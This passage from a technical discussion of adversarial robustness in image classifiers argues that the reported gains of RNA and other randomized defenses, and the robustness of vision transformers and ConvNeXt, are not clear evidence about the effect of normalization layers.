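A later study also makes it doubtful that RNA's gains come mainly from normalization. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023) started from a BN network with the same reported accuracies and injected random noise before its convolutional layers. Adding noise raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.7% to 62.3%, and multiplying by noise raised it to 63.8%. These gains are close to RNA's, although the noise is unrelated to the choice of normalization layer. Much of the apparent benefit in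 both studies may come from testing randomized networks with attacks designed for fixed ones.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that removing the randomness did not reduce robustness in any of the defenses it covers, because the robustness came from other effects. Randomness also gives an attacker extra chances if the system allows repeated attempts, whereas a fixed network gives the same answer to the same image every time. If an adversarial image fools 40% of RNA's paths, the chance of at least one success in five submissions is $1-0.6^5$, or about 92%.

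RNA's true robust accuracy is therefore unknown. Its results also do not favor per-image normalization over BN, since the network was less robust with each per-image layer alone than with BN.

### Vision transformers and ConvNeXt

A network with layer normalization need not be fragile, even though layer normalization gave poor results in residual networks. After pure adversarial training, the vision transformer in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* kept 54.2% accuracy on ImageNet under a combination of AutoAttack and another strong attack. In 2022, this was the best published robust accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 4.

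MadryLab's 50-layer BN network for the same budget is more than 20 points less accurate under PGD than the transformer. This gap is not evidence for layer normalization, because the two models differ in almost everything else too. The transformer has several times as many parameters and uses attention instead of convolutional filters. It was trained for 300 epochs with weight averaging and heavy data augmentation, including blending pairs of images.

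The training recipe alone can make a large difference. The previous best result, 47.6%, came from researchers who recommended weak augmentation for training robust transformers, but the newer paper credits part of its 6.6-point improvement to strong augmentation. Size also matters: when Xie and Yuille deepened their adversarially trained BN network from 152 to 638 layers, accuracy under 2,000-step PGD rose from 42.2% to 46.7%. That gain is about as large as many of the differences between normalization layers in Dong and colleagues' comparison.

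The same caution applies to ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with layer normalization taken from transformers. It also has larger filters and a different activation function from a standard residual network, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the normalization layer. A fair test would be to adversarially train the same transformer or ConvNeXt with different normalization layers, tuning the learning rate for each version.
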